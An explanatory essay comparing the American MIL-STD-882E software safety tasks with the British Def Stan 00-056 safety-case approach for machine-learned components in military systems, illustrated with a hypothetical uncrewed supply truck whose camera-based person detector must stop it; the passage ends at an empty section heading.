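# Prescriptive process standards versus argument-based assurance for military machine learning

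## What do the two approaches require of a developer?

System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for ways a machine could hurt people or destroy property and reduces the danger, from first design to disposal. Armed forces apply it to equipment ranging from trucks to missiles, mostly by writing a safety standard into the manufacturer's contract. The American standard is the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012, amended September 2023). The British counterpart is the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023).

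Both approaches use the terms hazard, mishap, risk and learned component. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unintended event that causes death, injury or damage. For example, a truck with worn brakes on a slope is a hazard because it could roll into a tent, which would be a mishap. Risk combines how bad the mishap would be with how likely it is. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules, such as an image detector trained on labelled photographs to pick out people.

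Engineers disagree about what a developer should have to do before an armed force trusts a machine-learned component with a dangerous job. The American standard MIL-STD-882E requires set analysis and testing tasks to control software risk, and it requires more of them when the software has more control over hazards. Some engineers argue that this approach fails for learned components because several of the tasks assume that a person can read and trace the software. They want the developer to provide a structured argument, based on evidence, that the component is safe, as in AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Other engineers would keep the American tasks and add new ones for data and training. They also warn that a persuasive argument can hide weak evidence.

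As a hypothetical example, an uncrewed supply truck drives between depots on a military base. It has a camera and a learned detector, and the detector must make the truck stop for people.

### From hazard to accepted risk

MIL-STD-882E sets out eight steps, which a program may repeat as the design changes. The program manager (the government official who runs the project) and the contractor first write down how they will manage hazards. They also open a hazard tracking system, a running record that both sides can read. Next they identify hazards using the hardware and software design, the intended use and surroundings, and accident data from similar equipment. They rate the risk of each hazard, list possible remedies, estimate what each would achieve, and build the chosen ones into the system. Then they check by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that the remedies are in place and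 work. An official with the proper authority must accept any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. The program office keeps the record up to date for as long as the equipment is in service, and if experience shows that a risk is higher than expected, an official with the proper authority must decide again whether to accept it.

The rating in the third step uses four categories of severity:

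- **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- **Marginal:** an injury or illness that costs one or more working days, moderate and reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
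- **Negligible:** anything milder.

Besides severity, the engineers rate each mishap's probability on six levels, from "frequent" down to "eliminated". An optional numerical scale defines "frequent" as one in ten or more and "improbable" as less than one in a million, over an exposure that the program must define, such as the life of one vehicle or a number of miles driven. A matrix then turns each pair of ratings into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. For a catastrophic mishap, the level is High at the three upper probabilities, Serious when the mishap is "remote" and Medium when it is "improbable". A hazard that could kill someone therefore stays at Medium or above until the engineers remove it altogether, and training or warnings do not count as removal.

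Remedies also have a fixed order of preference. For the truck, the best would be a layout that keeps people and vehicles on separate routes, which would eliminate the hazard. The next best are design changes that make the mishap less likely or less severe, such as a lower top speed. Engineered devices that interrupt the sequence of events, such as an automatic stop, come third, and warnings, such as a horn, come fourth. Signs, procedures, training and protective gear come last, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on them alone where the mishap could be catastrophic or critical. The learned detector is part of an automatic stop, so it falls in the third category.

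Department policy determines which official may formally accept each level of risk. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the future users must concur, in writing or by other formal means, before the official decides. The standard defines "acceptable risk" as the risk that this official is willing to accept without further mitigation.

### How the standard grades software

All of this depends on a probability, which engineers can often get from failure records for a pump or a brake line. For software, the Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single function "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data because most software is specific to one application. So the standard assesses software by severity and by how much control it has over dangerous hardware. It defines software to include computer data as well as instructions, which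 covers a trained network, since that consists largely of numbers fixed in training. The 2012 text does not distinguish such a network from other software.

The degree of control has five grades, the software control categories (SCC).

| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm, with no possibility that anything else will detect a fault and step in safely before the mishap |
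| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent a mishap |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with redundant and independent protection against each defined hazardous condition; or supplies information for critical decisions, with similar protection |
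| 4 | Influential | Supplies safety-related information to an operator, who need not act on it to avoid a mishap |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor supplies safety-significant information |

Category and severity together give the software criticality index (SwCI), which runs from 1, the most critical, to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
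|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the level of rigor (LOR), the set of analyses and tests that the developer must carry out. Analysis can extend down through four layers: the requirements (what the software must do), the architecture (how it is divided into parts), the design (how each part works) and the code.

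| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk level on record if the tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements, architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | Not a safety matter |

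An index of 1 means that the software matters greatly to safety and that the developer must spend more effort examining it. It does not mean that the design is unacceptable. The index is not a risk rating, because it does not account for how likely the software is to fail. The tasks are meant to raise confidence that the software will perform as specified and to find faults while engineers can still fix them.

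MIL-STD-882E largely leaves it to guidance documents to explain what an "analysis of design" consists of. The most practical of these is the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), which divides the work into thirteen process tasks. Early on, engineers break the system into functions, ask what would happen if each one failed, and rate the severity. They allocate the safety-related functions to particular pieces of software and give each piece its index. Later they trace every safety requirement to the architecture, to the hazard it addresses, and to the implementation. For code analysis, they choose the functions and modules that need it, decide what they are looking for, and then examine the software at the highest level of rigor. For testing, an appendix to the standard suggests feeding the software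 out-of-range inputs, provoking its failure modes, and repeating the whole test set after a change.

These software tables date from 2012. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, listed three changes in the 2023 amendment, none of them to the tables. The amendment added the reduction of harm to civilians, updated a reference to acquisition policy and reworded one general clause to make it contractually binding. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a successor, MIL-STD-882F, would follow if the department's standardization council approved one. An instruction supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026), dated 1 May, still refers to risk levels under MIL-STD-882E.

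### The truck, worked through

The hazard is that the truck drives toward a person while the detector reports a clear path. The mishap is a collision, and its severity is catastrophic because it could kill the person.

Suppose first that nobody rides in the truck or watches it remotely, and that only the detector can trigger the brakes. If the detector misses a person, nothing else can stop the truck in time, so the detector belongs in category 1. Category 1 and catastrophic severity give index 1, so the developer must analyse the detector's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety-specific testing.

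Now the engineers add an independent, conventional stopping system. A laser scanner on the bumper measures the distance to objects ahead, and a short program with fixed rules cuts the drive and applies the brakes when anything comes too near. The scanner shares no sensor, processor or power supply with the detector. The engineers also wire the drive so that the truck moves only while both systems report a clear path. The detector's "clear" is now a command that another system must complete, which matches part of the description of category 3. If the assessors agree on category 3, the index becomes 2 and the engineers no longer have to analyse the code. They must still do the other three analyses and the in-depth testing.

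Category 3 may not apply, because it calls for redundant, independent protection against each defined hazardous condition. The truck has only one scanner, which might miss a person lying in a rut, so a strict assessor could argue that the arrangement fits category 2 better, where other mechanisms only partly mitigate the hazard. For a catastrophic mishap, category 2 still gives index 1. On this reading, the new stopping system makes the truck safer but doesn't reduce the analysis the developer must do. Whether anyone must examine the detector's code therefore depends on how the assessor judges the stopping system, which is a separate part of the truck.

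Speed also affects the judgement. Suppose the scanner's range is 20 metres, the truck brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and the system takes half a second to react. At 30 kilometres an hour the truck needs about 13 metres to stop, so it can stop in time. At 60 it needs about 43 metres, and by the time the scanner responds a collision may be unavoidable. The same detector, with the same code, could belong in category 3 on a slow truck and category 1 on a fast one.

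The scanner's program also needs its own control category and index, because the standard counts any item that mitigates a potentially catastrophic hazard as safety-critical. The engineers have moved part of the burden from a learned component to a small program with written rules, which the established analyses were designed for. Many engineers would call that the main attraction of the arrangement.

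### What happens when tasks are incomplete

If a developer cannot finish the required tasks, or a program runs short of time or money, MIL-STD-882E requires the shortfall to be recorded as a contribution to the system's risk, at the level in the last column of the table above. It does not forbid the system. If code analysis is missing for the truck with no second safeguard, the recorded risk is High. The program manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the proper authority can accept a High risk, and must document that decision.

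Under this rule, the detector's risk is entered as High if the required examination did not take place, even if nobody has shown that the detector is dangerous. This brings the gap to the attention of a senior official and the users' representative, who must concur before the official can accept a High risk. Accepting the risk does not reduce it, however, because the truck still enters service with unexamined code.

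Finishing the tasks is also not enough, because the results may be bad. The appendix gives example criteria for rating the risk from a defect found during the work, based on how many independent safeguards remain between the defect and a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is High with no safeguards, Serious with one, Medium with two, and Low with three. A detector found to miss crouching people would rate High on the truck without the scanner and Serious on the truck with it. The appendix, which is non-binding guidance, also advises engineers to treat insufficient evidence as a risk in its own right.

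### The British safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Defence Standard 00-056 requires the contractor to produce one. The UK Ministry of Defence says the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The chain of claims and reasons linking the evidence to the conclusion is often called an assurance argument.

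The British standard has no counterpart to the American criticality matrix and sets no integrity levels for software. It lets the contractor choose methods, tools and techniques, but requires the contractor to justify the choice. In the safety case, the contractor must explain why its methods of hazard analysis and safety analysis were adequate and suitable, and show that the arguments and evidence are sound, comprehensive and trustworthy. The evidence should be objective where practicable. It must also be diverse, so that one faulty test or doubtful figure does not invalidate the whole argument.

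Contractors' engineering work must be able to detect counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim, as well as evidence that supports one. Readers of the safety case report must be able to find any counter-evidence that turned up. Where evidence falls short, the report must give a reason for operating the system anyway and a way to reduce the remaining risk.

A safety case for the truck might open with the claim that the vehicle can safely carry supplies on the tracks of one base, in daylight, at up to 30 kilometres an hour. Engineers call such a set of conditions an operational design domain. To support that claim, the developer could argue that the detector finds nearly everyone on those tracks, and that the scanner stops the truck for anyone the detector misses. The first argument would need test results from recorded images and from live trials with dummies, two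 kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The second would need braking trials and an analysis showing that no single fault can disable both systems. If the truck ran over a dummy lying in long grass in one trial, the developer would have to include that run in the safety case, investigate it, say whether it undermines the claim, and perhaps narrow the claim to tracks with mown verges.

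Britain is as clear as the United States about who decides whether a risk is acceptable. The contractor makes the safety argument, but only an accountable person, a named official who answers for the risk to life, may judge that the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". That phrase, from British safety law, means that any further reduction would require money, time or trouble grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The ministry may also appoint an independent safety auditor, and the contractor must give the auditor reasonable access to its safety information. Commanders in the field receive a command summary, a short extract of what they need to know to use the equipment safely.

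The notes to the 2023 edition already address machine learning. Contractors must normally keep records that link each safety requirement to its source and show that the system meets it. According to the notes, it may not be possible to trace a requirement through to the software when machine learning is used. If it isn't, the contractor must preserve the intent of the requirement, set out its approach in the safety management plan and supply alternative arguments. The notes do not describe what a good alternative argument would contain.

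### A difference of degree

The contrast between the American and British standards is easy to overstate, because both have changed how much they prescribe, and not always in the same direction. The American edition of 2000 replaced a prescriptive standard with one that specified "what, not how", but the 2012 edition restored the task descriptions at the request of government and industry (Walker, 2012, *MIL-STD-882E*). Britain moved away from prescription in January 2005, when the third issue of its standard stopped mandating specific processes and called for suppliers to justify their systems through safety cases, partly to gain flexibility (Hamilton, *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*).

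The American tasks are also less fixed than the word "prescriptive" suggests. Besides the software analyses, MIL-STD-882E contains 25 numbered tasks, including a preliminary hazard analysis, a functional hazard analysis and a safety assessment report. Of these, a contractor must perform only those the contract names. If the contract cites the standard but names no task, only the definitions and general requirements apply. The software tables are part of those general requirements, but a program may tailor the tables with formal approval under its service's rules. The guidance adds that a tailored matrix should require at least as much rigor as the original.

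Much therefore depends on how well the government writes the contract. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities warn that a safety program will probably fall short if the statement of work does not define the developer's tasks and products. They recommend putting ten of the numbered tasks on contract, and an eleventh where several systems must work together. Their detailed table of software tasks can also be tailored if both the buyer and the developer approve the result. Some engineers find the standard too loose. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that it does little to define specific mitigation strategies for different degrees of risk, and supplements it with ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles.

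A British safety case also requires a lot of process. Before the contractor can argue that a system is safe, it must run a safety management system, agree a safety management plan with the ministry, keep a hazard log, audit its own work and that of its subcontractors, and control every design change. In the 2023 edition, the ministry changed the remaining "should" clauses to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. Following a recognised process can even be the main part of the argument. If a risk is broadly acceptable to begin with, the contractor may show that it is as low as reasonably practicable by citing current codes, standards and good practice.

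British requirements can be tailored to the contract, much as American ones can. The guidance volume, Part 2 of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), marks each clause as mandatory or open to tailoring. It allows the ministry to substitute an equivalent, accept partial compliance, waive a clause or add a new one. A contractor may propose such changes, but only the ministry can grant them. The contractor may also work to another standard if someone first compares it with 00-056 and the safety plan addresses any gaps. One annex covers adopting MIL-STD-882E, so a British safety case can rest partly on the American tasks.

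American practice also involves some argument, but requires less of it in writing. The software appendix to MIL-STD-882E describes evidence that "supports the conclusion" that the controls on a hazard are good enough for the proper authority to accept the remaining risk. This is a basic safety argument, but the standard does not require the developer to write out the steps between evidence and conclusion, which would let a sceptical reader challenge each one.

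The two approaches differ most clearly in what counts as a gap. The truck's developer might complete every task at index 2 but hold all its live trials in dry weather. In the United States, the record of software tasks would show no shortfall. A careful hazard analysis should still cover rain, because it has to consider the environment in which the truck will work, but the risk would not be recorded as Serious by default. In Britain, the developer must claim safety for a stated environment, so it has to either exclude rain or explain why dry trials are enough. Another developer might have ample trials in all weathers but no second safeguard on its truck and no analysis of the detector's code. In the United States, the risk would be recorded as High until somebody did the work or accepted the risk. In Britain, there would be no automatic penalty, but the developer would have to convince the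 ministry that the trials make up for the missing analysis.

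## Does a machine-learned component break the task model?

The claim that learned components defeat MIL-STD-882E rests on an argument with five steps:

1. The most critical software needs analysis of its code.
2. Analysing the code of a learned component reveals little about what the component has learned.
3. Engineers cannot trace safety requirements down to the part of the component that meets them.
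4. Tests cannot cover the inputs that the component will meet.
5. Completing the required tasks therefore no longer justifies confidence in the software.

Nagy and Sivapragasam made most of this argument in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), which reports research funded by the US Navy's weapon safety office. They concluded that if a learned function could cause a catastrophic mishap, performing the full level-of-rigor tasks on it "would likely be impossible".

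To look for gaps in current practice, they designed an imaginary system in which two robots carry dangerous packages to one person. Handing a package to anyone else would be catastrophic. Each robot recognises the recipient in profile using a neural network, a learned component that passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic. The team had analysed the design but was still building the software when it published. Its verdict is therefore a judgement by working safety engineers about what the tasks demand, rather than the result of a failed attempt to carry them out on a finished network.

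### How far the need for code analysis reaches

The first step holds for the truck's detector if nothing else can stop the truck, because the detector is then at criticality index 1. Nagy and Sivapragasam favour redesigning systems to reach index 2, as the independent scanner may do for the truck, but they note that a learned component is often the only part of a system that processes the data and acts on it.

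Redesign also helps less than the standard's own tables suggest, because the detailed task list from the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities still includes several code-based tasks at indices 2 and 3. At indices 1, 2 and 3, the developer must trace the code to the safety requirements and write tests that run every statement. At indices 1 and 2, the tests must also achieve condition/decision coverage, which is stricter. Index 1 adds a detailed walk-through of the code and the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The developer of a detector at index 2 must therefore still complete tasks that depend on readable code, unless the buyer and the developer agree to tailor them.

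The standard does not explain how to apply any of this to a neural network. A speaker at an October 2023 conference of the NDIA, the American defence industry's association, noted that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning.

### What code coverage measures

Coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a program. Suppose the truck's scanner program has one rule: apply the brakes if an object is near and the truck is moving, or if the scanner reports a fault.

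brake = (near AND moving) OR fault

The rule has one decision and three true-or-false conditions, which allow eight combinations. MC/DC requires tests that show each condition changing the decision while the others stay the same, and four tests are enough here.

| Test | Near | Moving | Fault | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Do not brake |
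| 3 | Yes | No | No | Do not brake |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether an object is near, and they give different results. Tests 1 and 3 isolate movement in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the fault signal.

Suppose the programmer typed OR where the rule needs AND. Test 2 exposes the mistake, because the program brakes when nothing is near. Tests that satisfy the weaker measures can miss it. Test 1 alone runs every statement, since there is nothing to execute when the program decides not to brake, and the faulty program passes it. Condition/decision coverage requires each condition, and the decision itself, to be true in at least one test and false in another. A test with every condition true and a test with every condition false are enough, and the faulty program passes both. For software made of rules, the stricter measure is worth the extra effort.

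### The same measure on a neural network

Take the smallest possible learned detector, with two inputs. An earlier stage rates each image from 0 to 1 for upright shape (*u*) and for contrast (*c*). The detector then computes

score = 2*u* + *c* − 2

and reports a person if the score is above zero. The numbers 2, 1 and −2 are its weights, and they came from training.

A standing person with *u* = 1 and *c* = 0.5 scores 0.5, so the detector reports a person. An empty track with *u* = 0 and *c* = 0.5 scores −1.5, so it reports a clear path. The program contains one decision with one condition, and these two tests produce both outcomes, so they achieve full MC/DC. But a crouching person with *u* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.5 scores −0.7, and the truck drives on. Every line of the program works as its author intended. The fault is in the weights, which MC/DC does not cover.

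A real detector repeats this arithmetic with millions of weights, but its code is barely longer. Apart from ordinary code that prepares images and merges overlapping detections, a typical design needs a few loops that multiply and add, a comparison that replaces negative sums with zero, and a final comparison that turns the score into a report. One photograph usually produces both outcomes of the first comparison many thousands of times, so a photograph with a person and another without can complete MC/DC for the network's arithmetic. If an engineer then replaced the weights with those of a network trained to recognise cats, two suitable pictures could again achieve full coverage of the same code.

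A tester could tighten the measure by treating every unit of the network as a separate decision and requiring each to produce both a positive and a negative sum during the tests. A modest set of photographs could probably satisfy that too. A network with 1,000 such units has 2^1000 combinations of positive and negative sums, a 302-digit number. Many of those combinations can never occur, but the network's failure to detect a person may depend on one that can.

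Code analysis still finds real faults. The Joint Services guide tells reviewers to ask whether the timing is right, whether parallel processes can corrupt shared data, and whether the author has allowed for abnormal inputs. These questions suit the detector's program as well as any other. If the camera froze and kept sending the same picture of an empty track, the truck could kill someone however good the training was, and a code review might reveal that nobody had planned for it. Reviewers must also ask whether the programmers interpreted the requirements correctly and whether the code contains unintended functionality, but these questions have no useful answer for weights. At index 1, they must also verify that every variable in a safety-critical module has a predefined behaviour that serves the module's objective, but nobody decided in advance what each of the millions of weights should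 do.

Nagy and Sivapragasam say that engineers can assess traditional software with methods such as code review and MC/DC, but that current methods cannot analyse a trained system. They are right that these methods reveal little, but only some of the tasks are impossible. Reviewers cannot honestly claim to have walked through millions of weights or checked the purpose of each. MC/DC is the bigger worry because it is easy to complete but reveals almost nothing. The record then looks sound, whereas a task the developer cannot do leaves a visible gap.

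The standard's definition of software includes computer data, so a strict assessor can argue that a developer who tested the program but ignored the weights has analysed only a small part of the software and has not completed the task. This is not explicit in the software tables, so the result depends on the assessor insisting on it.

The diagnosis also depends on the kind of learned component. The Navy team's imaginary mission planner includes a naïve Bayes classifier, an old and simple method, which chooses among five options using 17 attributes. Nagy and Sivapragasam write that computing time makes even small systems almost impossible to test exhaustively. For this classifier, that depends on how many values each attribute can take. If each could only be yes, no or missing, there would be about 129 million possible inputs, which an ordinary computer could run in minutes. With ten values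 per attribute there would be 10^17, which would take about 3,000 years at a million a second. A person can also read such a classifier, because each of its numbers has a meaning, such as how often a certain attribute goes with a certain option. For a small learned decision tree, which consists of nested if-then rules, MC/DC would require tests of every branch. The objection is strongest against large neural networks, which the truck's detector and most modern image recognition use.

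### Where tracing stops

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, describes the layers in which software requirements usually come. System-level requirements lead to high-level software requirements, which set out what the software must do. Those lead to low-level requirements, which set out how the software will do it, and then to the code. Engineers expect to follow the links in both directions.

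The truck's system-level requirement is that it must not hit people. A high-level requirement for the scanner program is to cut the drive when an object comes too near. A low-level requirement is to do so when two successive readings fall below a set distance, and a reviewer can point to the line of code that does this. The detector's high-level requirement, to report any person on the track within 40 metres, is just as easy to write. But nobody writes down how the detector should do this. Instead, training adjusts the network's weights until it gives the right answers on labelled photographs. According to the MOD, AI projects, especially machine-learning ones, often lose traceability in both directions at the low-level stage.

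Reviewers need the downward link from requirements to code to confirm by reading that the software meets each requirement, and the upward link from code to requirements to confirm that it does nothing else. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that aviation engineers rely on these links to justify every line of code on an aircraft. A trained network is one long expression of weights, so no part of it corresponds to a requirement, and training can introduce behaviour that the usual activities neither measure nor prevent. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. In hand-written software, a reviewer could have noticed that no requirement called for a rule about snow and asked why it was there.

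In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) of the US Naval Postgraduate School identified a more basic difficulty. Verification means comparing software with a specification, and a learned component's specification is implicit in its data. Nobody can define "person" in terms of pixels, so even before engineers try to trace anything, they have no complete description to compare the detector with. They can instead set limits on the component and show that anything it does within them is safe. Kroll and Berzins consider such claims strong but warn that the claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate.

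Tracing is still possible if it leads to the data instead of the code. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus Defence and Space worked through a hypothetical network that finds the receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera images during refuelling. One system requirement was that the network work under clear and cloudy skies, which they refined into four lighting conditions (sunny or cloudy, in the morning or afternoon). From these they derived three requirements that an auditor could trace back to the original: each condition must supply a quarter of the images in the main datasets, every image must carry a record of its lighting, and lighting must be classified by average brightness in a specified way.

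Such a chain shows that the developer collected the right pictures, but only tests can show whether the network learned to cope with a cloudy morning. The MOD's own rule also leaves this for engineers to show. Where they cannot break a requirement down, they must demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet its intent. The refuelling example does not show that tracing to data would be enough where a failure could kill someone, because De Cacqueray and colleagues rated a failure as no worse than minor and assigned the network level D, the second lowest of civil aviation's five assurance levels.

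### Can tests cover the inputs?

No test programme can try every possible image. A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^307,200 possible versions, a number with about 740,000 digits. Engineers cannot test ordinary software exhaustively either. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. If confidence required exhaustive testing, engineers could not have confidence in most of the software that MIL-STD-882E already covers.

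The main difference is how safely a tester can generalize from tested inputs to untested ones. If the scanner program brakes for anything nearer than 20 metres, the tester can read that threshold in the code, test at 19.9, 20 and 20.1 metres, and expect the program to treat 5 and 12 metres alike. For a network, the same inference depends on what the National Academies call smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should produce a response between theirs.

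Networks can violate that assumption. RobustBench, a public benchmark, tests image classifiers against small, deliberately chosen changes to the picture. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not raised accuracy on it much above 70 per cent. Mathematical proofs can guarantee that certain small changes will not alter an answer, but the National Academies judged that they covered only very restricted kinds of change and did not scale to large networks. Verification therefore had to rely on testing.

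Testing can still support a statistical claim. If a detector finds the person in every one of *n* independent trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*, which comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*. So 3,000 trials without a miss support a rate below one in a thousand. The standard's "improbable" level for mishaps begins at one in a million. If the detector alone had to meet that figure, it would need about three million trials without a miss.

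Detectors even have an advantage here, because engineers can measure a detector's miss rate directly, whereas MIL-STD-882E rules out estimating a software function's failure probability from historical data. But the measurement is reliable only if the trials are independent and resemble service. Successive video frames are not independent. If the detector misses a crouching person in one frame because of their posture, it will probably miss them in the next ten. Kroll and Berzins argue that performance in the field will fall below laboratory estimates, because a finite dataset cannot represent everything that happens in an open environment. Vidot and colleagues describe mathematical bounds on the gap between a network's measured error and its true error, but these bounds also usually depend on the trials resembling service.

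SERC, a university research centre that works for the US Department of Defense, recommends moving from fixed performance figures to a deliberate search for failures. Its *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) proposes using optimisation to find conditions that disprove a safety assumption. For the truck, a program could vary the light, posture and background of simulated people until the detector missed one. The standard's requirement for in-depth safety-specific testing allows this, and the Joint Services task list already calls for tests of abnormal inputs and failure conditions at indices 1 and 2. The testing task is still usable for a learned component, but the developer now has to explain how the trials represent the place where the truck will work.

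### What completed tasks are worth

The last step of the argument is that MIL-STD-882E does not explain why these particular tasks should produce the confidence they are meant to give. The standard's definition of level of rigor, which an NDIA tutorial reproduces, refers to the analysis and verification needed for "a sufficient level of confidence".

People who write software by hand misunderstand requirements, divide the system badly or write wrong lines of code, and the standard has a task aimed at each kind of mistake. The Joint Services guide names poor or missing requirements as the primary cause of software defects, and its process tasks repeatedly address requirements. Learned components add other causes of failure. The National Academies list gaps in the training data, a tendency to perform worse on rare cases in order to do better on common ones, accidental correlations and mislabelled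 images. The software tasks are not specifically designed to find any of these, so completing them removes a smaller share of the dangerous faults. Completing them still justifies some confidence. For example, an engineer who has analysed the truck's architecture knows that the scanner and the detector have separate power supplies, whatever the detector has learned.

Large parts of the standard do not depend on reading code. Functional hazard analysis examines what would happen if each function failed, and Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gaps in how it identifies the functions that matter to safety. Severity, control category and criticality index are the same whether or not the function is learned. Their finding does not cover why a function might fail, and they proposed additions to the more detailed analysis of subsystems. The MOD still requires hazard analysis for AI and extends it to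 failures in the data. De Cacqueray and colleagues report that ED-324/ARP6983, a forthcoming civil aviation standard for machine learning, also relies on existing safety processes to assess learned components.

One established technique suits learned components particularly well. Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a mishap, to estimate how likely the mishap is. The Joint Services guide tells them to set the failure probability of software to one, so that they can see how much the design depends on it. If they do this for the truck's detector and estimate that the scanner system misses one person in a thousand, the tree gives one collision for every thousand people in the truck's path, however good or bad the network is. For the truck without a scanner, the same calculation gives a collision for every person in its path, which shows how much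 that design depends on the detector.

The rule on incomplete tasks is another safeguard, since a recorded High risk is much better than a false pass. But it depends on somebody recognising that the task is incomplete, and a perfect MC/DC score can hide that. The rule also gives every network at index 1 with incomplete code analysis the same default rating of High, whether it has had two years of trials in all weathers or a single afternoon of trials. The formal risk assessment could describe that difference.

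In Nagy and Sivapragasam's table of interested parties, a program manager under pressure to meet a military requirement accepts the risk, and the soldier who uses the equipment assumes that it is safe. These entries describe what the team expected to happen rather than actual cases.

### Three conclusions of different reach

Someone who accepts these objections could conclude that the whole standard fails, that some of its software tasks fail, or that the tasks work but no longer justify confidence without further reasons. Nagy and Sivapragasam's wording fits more than one of these conclusions. They call current system safety methods inadequate for learned functions, yet describe functional hazard analysis as still valid. Considering each task separately for the truck's neural detector distinguishes the possibilities.

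| Task | Can the developer do it? | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Functional hazard analysis | Yes | How much harm a missed person could cause |
| Requirements analysis | In part, without a full definition of "person" | Which conditions the data and tests must include |
| Architecture analysis | Yes | Whether the scanner is independent of the detector |
| Design analysis | In part | How the network's layers connect, but not why its answers should be right |
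| Tracing code to requirements | Only for the surrounding program | That the program handles images and signals as required |
| Code walk-through | Only for the surrounding program | Faults in timing, memory and input handling |
| MC/DC | Yes, with very few images | Almost nothing about learned behaviour |
| Safety-specific testing | Yes | How often the detector fails in conditions like those tested |

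Hazard analysis, architecture analysis and the procedure for accepting risk work much as before, so this comparison contradicts the claim that the whole standard fails. However, the official who accepts the risk may have less information on which to base the decision.

The narrower claim that some software tasks fail is correct for the walk-through, code tracing and MC/DC when engineers apply them to a large neural network. Explaining the results more carefully would not make these tasks adequate, because two photographs that complete MC/DC contain no information about a crouching person. These tasks need replacements that examine the data, the training and the trained network.

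Testing and requirements analysis produce useful information about a learned component, but somebody has to justify treating that information as sufficient. For the truck, the developer would have to explain why 3,000 trials on one test track are enough evidence of how it will perform at another base, with different vegetation, uniforms and weather. A committee could add a task requiring every developer to give such an explanation, but the explanation would have to differ for each system.

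## How could the existing tasks be extended to machine learning?

Engineers who want to keep MIL-STD-882E can deal with the tasks that don't work for neural networks in two ways. They can give the learned component less control over the hazard, so that fewer tasks are required, or they can write new tasks that examine the data, the training and the trained network. Navy researchers have worked on both and published much of the available detail.

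### Giving the learned component less control

Nagy and Sivapragasam think that giving learned components less control is the most effective way to raise confidence in them until someone finds a better way to analyse them. The truck's scanner is one way to do this, and a human check is another. Suppose a remote operator watches the truck's camera feed and can stop the truck. If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and the radio link adds half a second, the truck needs about 25 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour and about 68 metres from 60. The detector has to report people within 40 metres, and an operator looking at the same picture may not see much further. An assessor might therefore count the operator as a safeguard at the lower speed but not at the higher one. Mud on the lens would also blind both the operator and the detector.

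Reducing the software's control lowers the number of required tasks only up to a point. Software that controls dangerous hardware can be rated no better than Category 3, which still requires most of the tasks if a mishap could be catastrophic.

A monitor simple enough to analyse is also cruder than the component it checks. The truck's scanner cannot distinguish a person from tall grass, so the truck stops for both. If false stops delay deliveries, users have a reason to shorten the scanner's range or switch it off, which would restore the reliance on the detector that the engineers had removed.

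### The two-robot exercise

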